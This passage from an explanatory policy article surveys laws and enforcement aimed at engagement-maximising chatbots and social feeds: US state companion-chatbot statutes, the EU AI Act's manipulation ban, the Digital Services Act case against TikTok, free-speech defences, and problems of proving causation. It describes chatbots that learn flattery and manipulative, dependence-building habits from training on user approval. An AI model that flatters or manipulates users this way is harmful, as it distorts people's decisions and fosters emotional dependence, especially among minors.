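| California SB 243 (in effect since January 2026) | Disclosure that the chatbot is not human; a protocol for suicide and self-harm | Reminders to take a break every three hours, for minors |
| Washington HB 2225 (2026) | Disclosure, repeated hourly for minors; protocols for suicidal thoughts and eating disorders | Measures against manipulative techniques, for minors |
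| Oregon SB 1546 (takes effect in 2027) | Disclosure; a suicide prevention protocol | No simulated romantic interest or emotional dependence, for minors |

California's law also requires operators to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors. An early draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that clause before they passed the bill.

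Washington came closer to restricting the pursuit of engagement. As introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* would have banned techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, such as prompting the user to return for companionship or offering excessive praise. The amended text, *ESHB 2225*, requires operators to "implement reasonable measures" against such techniques, so a company could comply by making a serious effort that sometimes fails. Oregon leaves enforcement to users, who can sue for $1,000 per violation if they have suffered an injury or a loss, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*.

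These laws may miss many of the conversations that worry people. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* notes that Washington and Oregon struggle to define a companion chatbot, and JCOTS thinks the category makes little sense for policy, because people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. Most of the protections against manipulation cover only minors, although much of the evidence of delusions and emotional dependence comes from adults.

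Congress had passed no chatbot law by August. The House of Representatives had approved the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not human, offer crisis resources and suggest breaks. The GUARD Act, still at an early stage, would bar minors from AI companions.

### European rules on manipulation and addictive design

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025, for users of any age. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million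 or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A company could break the rule without wanting to manipulate anyone, because the rule applies when distorting people's behaviour is either the "objective" or the "effect" of the system. This matters for chatbots that learn manipulative habits from training on approval. But the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue about whether the rule covers techniques that nobody chose, and ordinary flattery may not cause significant harm.

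Article 5 also doesn't specify what to compare the decision with. Suppose 100 people are thinking of stopping a medicine they need, and 30 stop after talking to a flattering chatbot. If 20 would have stopped after talking to a neutral chatbot, the flattery led to ten more harmful decisions. If 35 would have stopped without any chatbot, the flattering one prevented five. An experiment can measure these numbers, but someone first has to choose the comparison. The most sensible comparison seems to be a version of the chatbot without the disputed technique, since the ban concerns techniques and not chatbots in general.

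The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing, and to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people with points for watching and liking videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made its commitment to do so legally binding.

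In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app breaks the law through its addictive design. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, and said that TikTok should phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings meritless and can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission has also been investigating Facebook and Instagram over similar concerns since May 2024.

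### Is it speech?

The US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, and companies argue that this protection covers how they arrange posts. The Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), treating a feed that follows a platform's own content standards as expression. But it did not decide whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to how users behave. A feed ranked purely by predicted engagement is close to that description, so a company that says its feed merely gives people what they want may weaken its claim that the feed is expression.

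For chatbots, the question is whether their output is speech at all. Character.AI argued that it is when the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage, and the parties later settled, so the case did not resolve the question. JCOTS adds that the Constitution protects a right to listen, which users could invoke if a state restricted what chatbots may write to them.

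A rule about notifications at 2 a.m. therefore seems fairly safe from this objection. A ban on excessive praise is more vulnerable to it, because enforcing the ban means judging what the chatbot wrote.

### Proving that a design caused a harm

Dickinson thinks causation is one of the companies' better defences, because a plaintiff has to show that a specific feature harmed her. Suppose 10 in 100 teenagers would become depressed without a feature, and 15 in 100 do with it. The feature would be responsible for a third of the cases, which is a serious harm to the population. But a civil court usually asks what is more likely than not, and on those numbers alone any one teenager's depression probably had another cause.

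A plaintiff can add evidence about her own life, such as when her symptoms began and how she used the app. K.G.M. persuaded ten of twelve jurors, but a verdict about one person is weak evidence about a feature's average effect.

Deception claims partly avoid the problem because they mainly concern what the company told the public and what it knew. This helps explain why the states rely on them so heavily. But a company could fix the deception by changing its statements without changing the product.

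### Does any rule limit what a system may be trained to maximise?

None of these laws, verdicts or settlements limits which metrics a company may train or select a system to increase. Most of the chatbot rules concern disclosure, crisis response and minors. A company could comply fully with SB 243 and still choose each new model by how often adults return to use it.

A few rules come closer to limiting the objective itself. Washington and Oregon restrict some behaviour that training on engagement might produce, and Article 5 prohibits the most harmful results of that training. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, and a federal appeals court let most of California's stand in 2025. Those laws limit the data a feed may use, not its objective, so a feed that showed every child the posts with the most replies could be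 legal. The Commission's demand that TikTok adapt its recommender could limit the objective, depending on what the final decision requires.

Regulating behaviour instead has practical advantages. Outsiders can't see a company's reward signals, and a company could easily evade a ban on maximising time spent by maximising return visits. Behaviour is easier to check. For example, a regulator enforcing Washington's law could repeat the farewell test that De Freitas and colleagues ran on companion apps. Such a test would miss subtler behaviour and behaviour that appears only with vulnerable users. To find these, a regulator would need access to the company's own experiments. The auditor in the Meta settlement, who can examine internal data and question staff, is a possible model.
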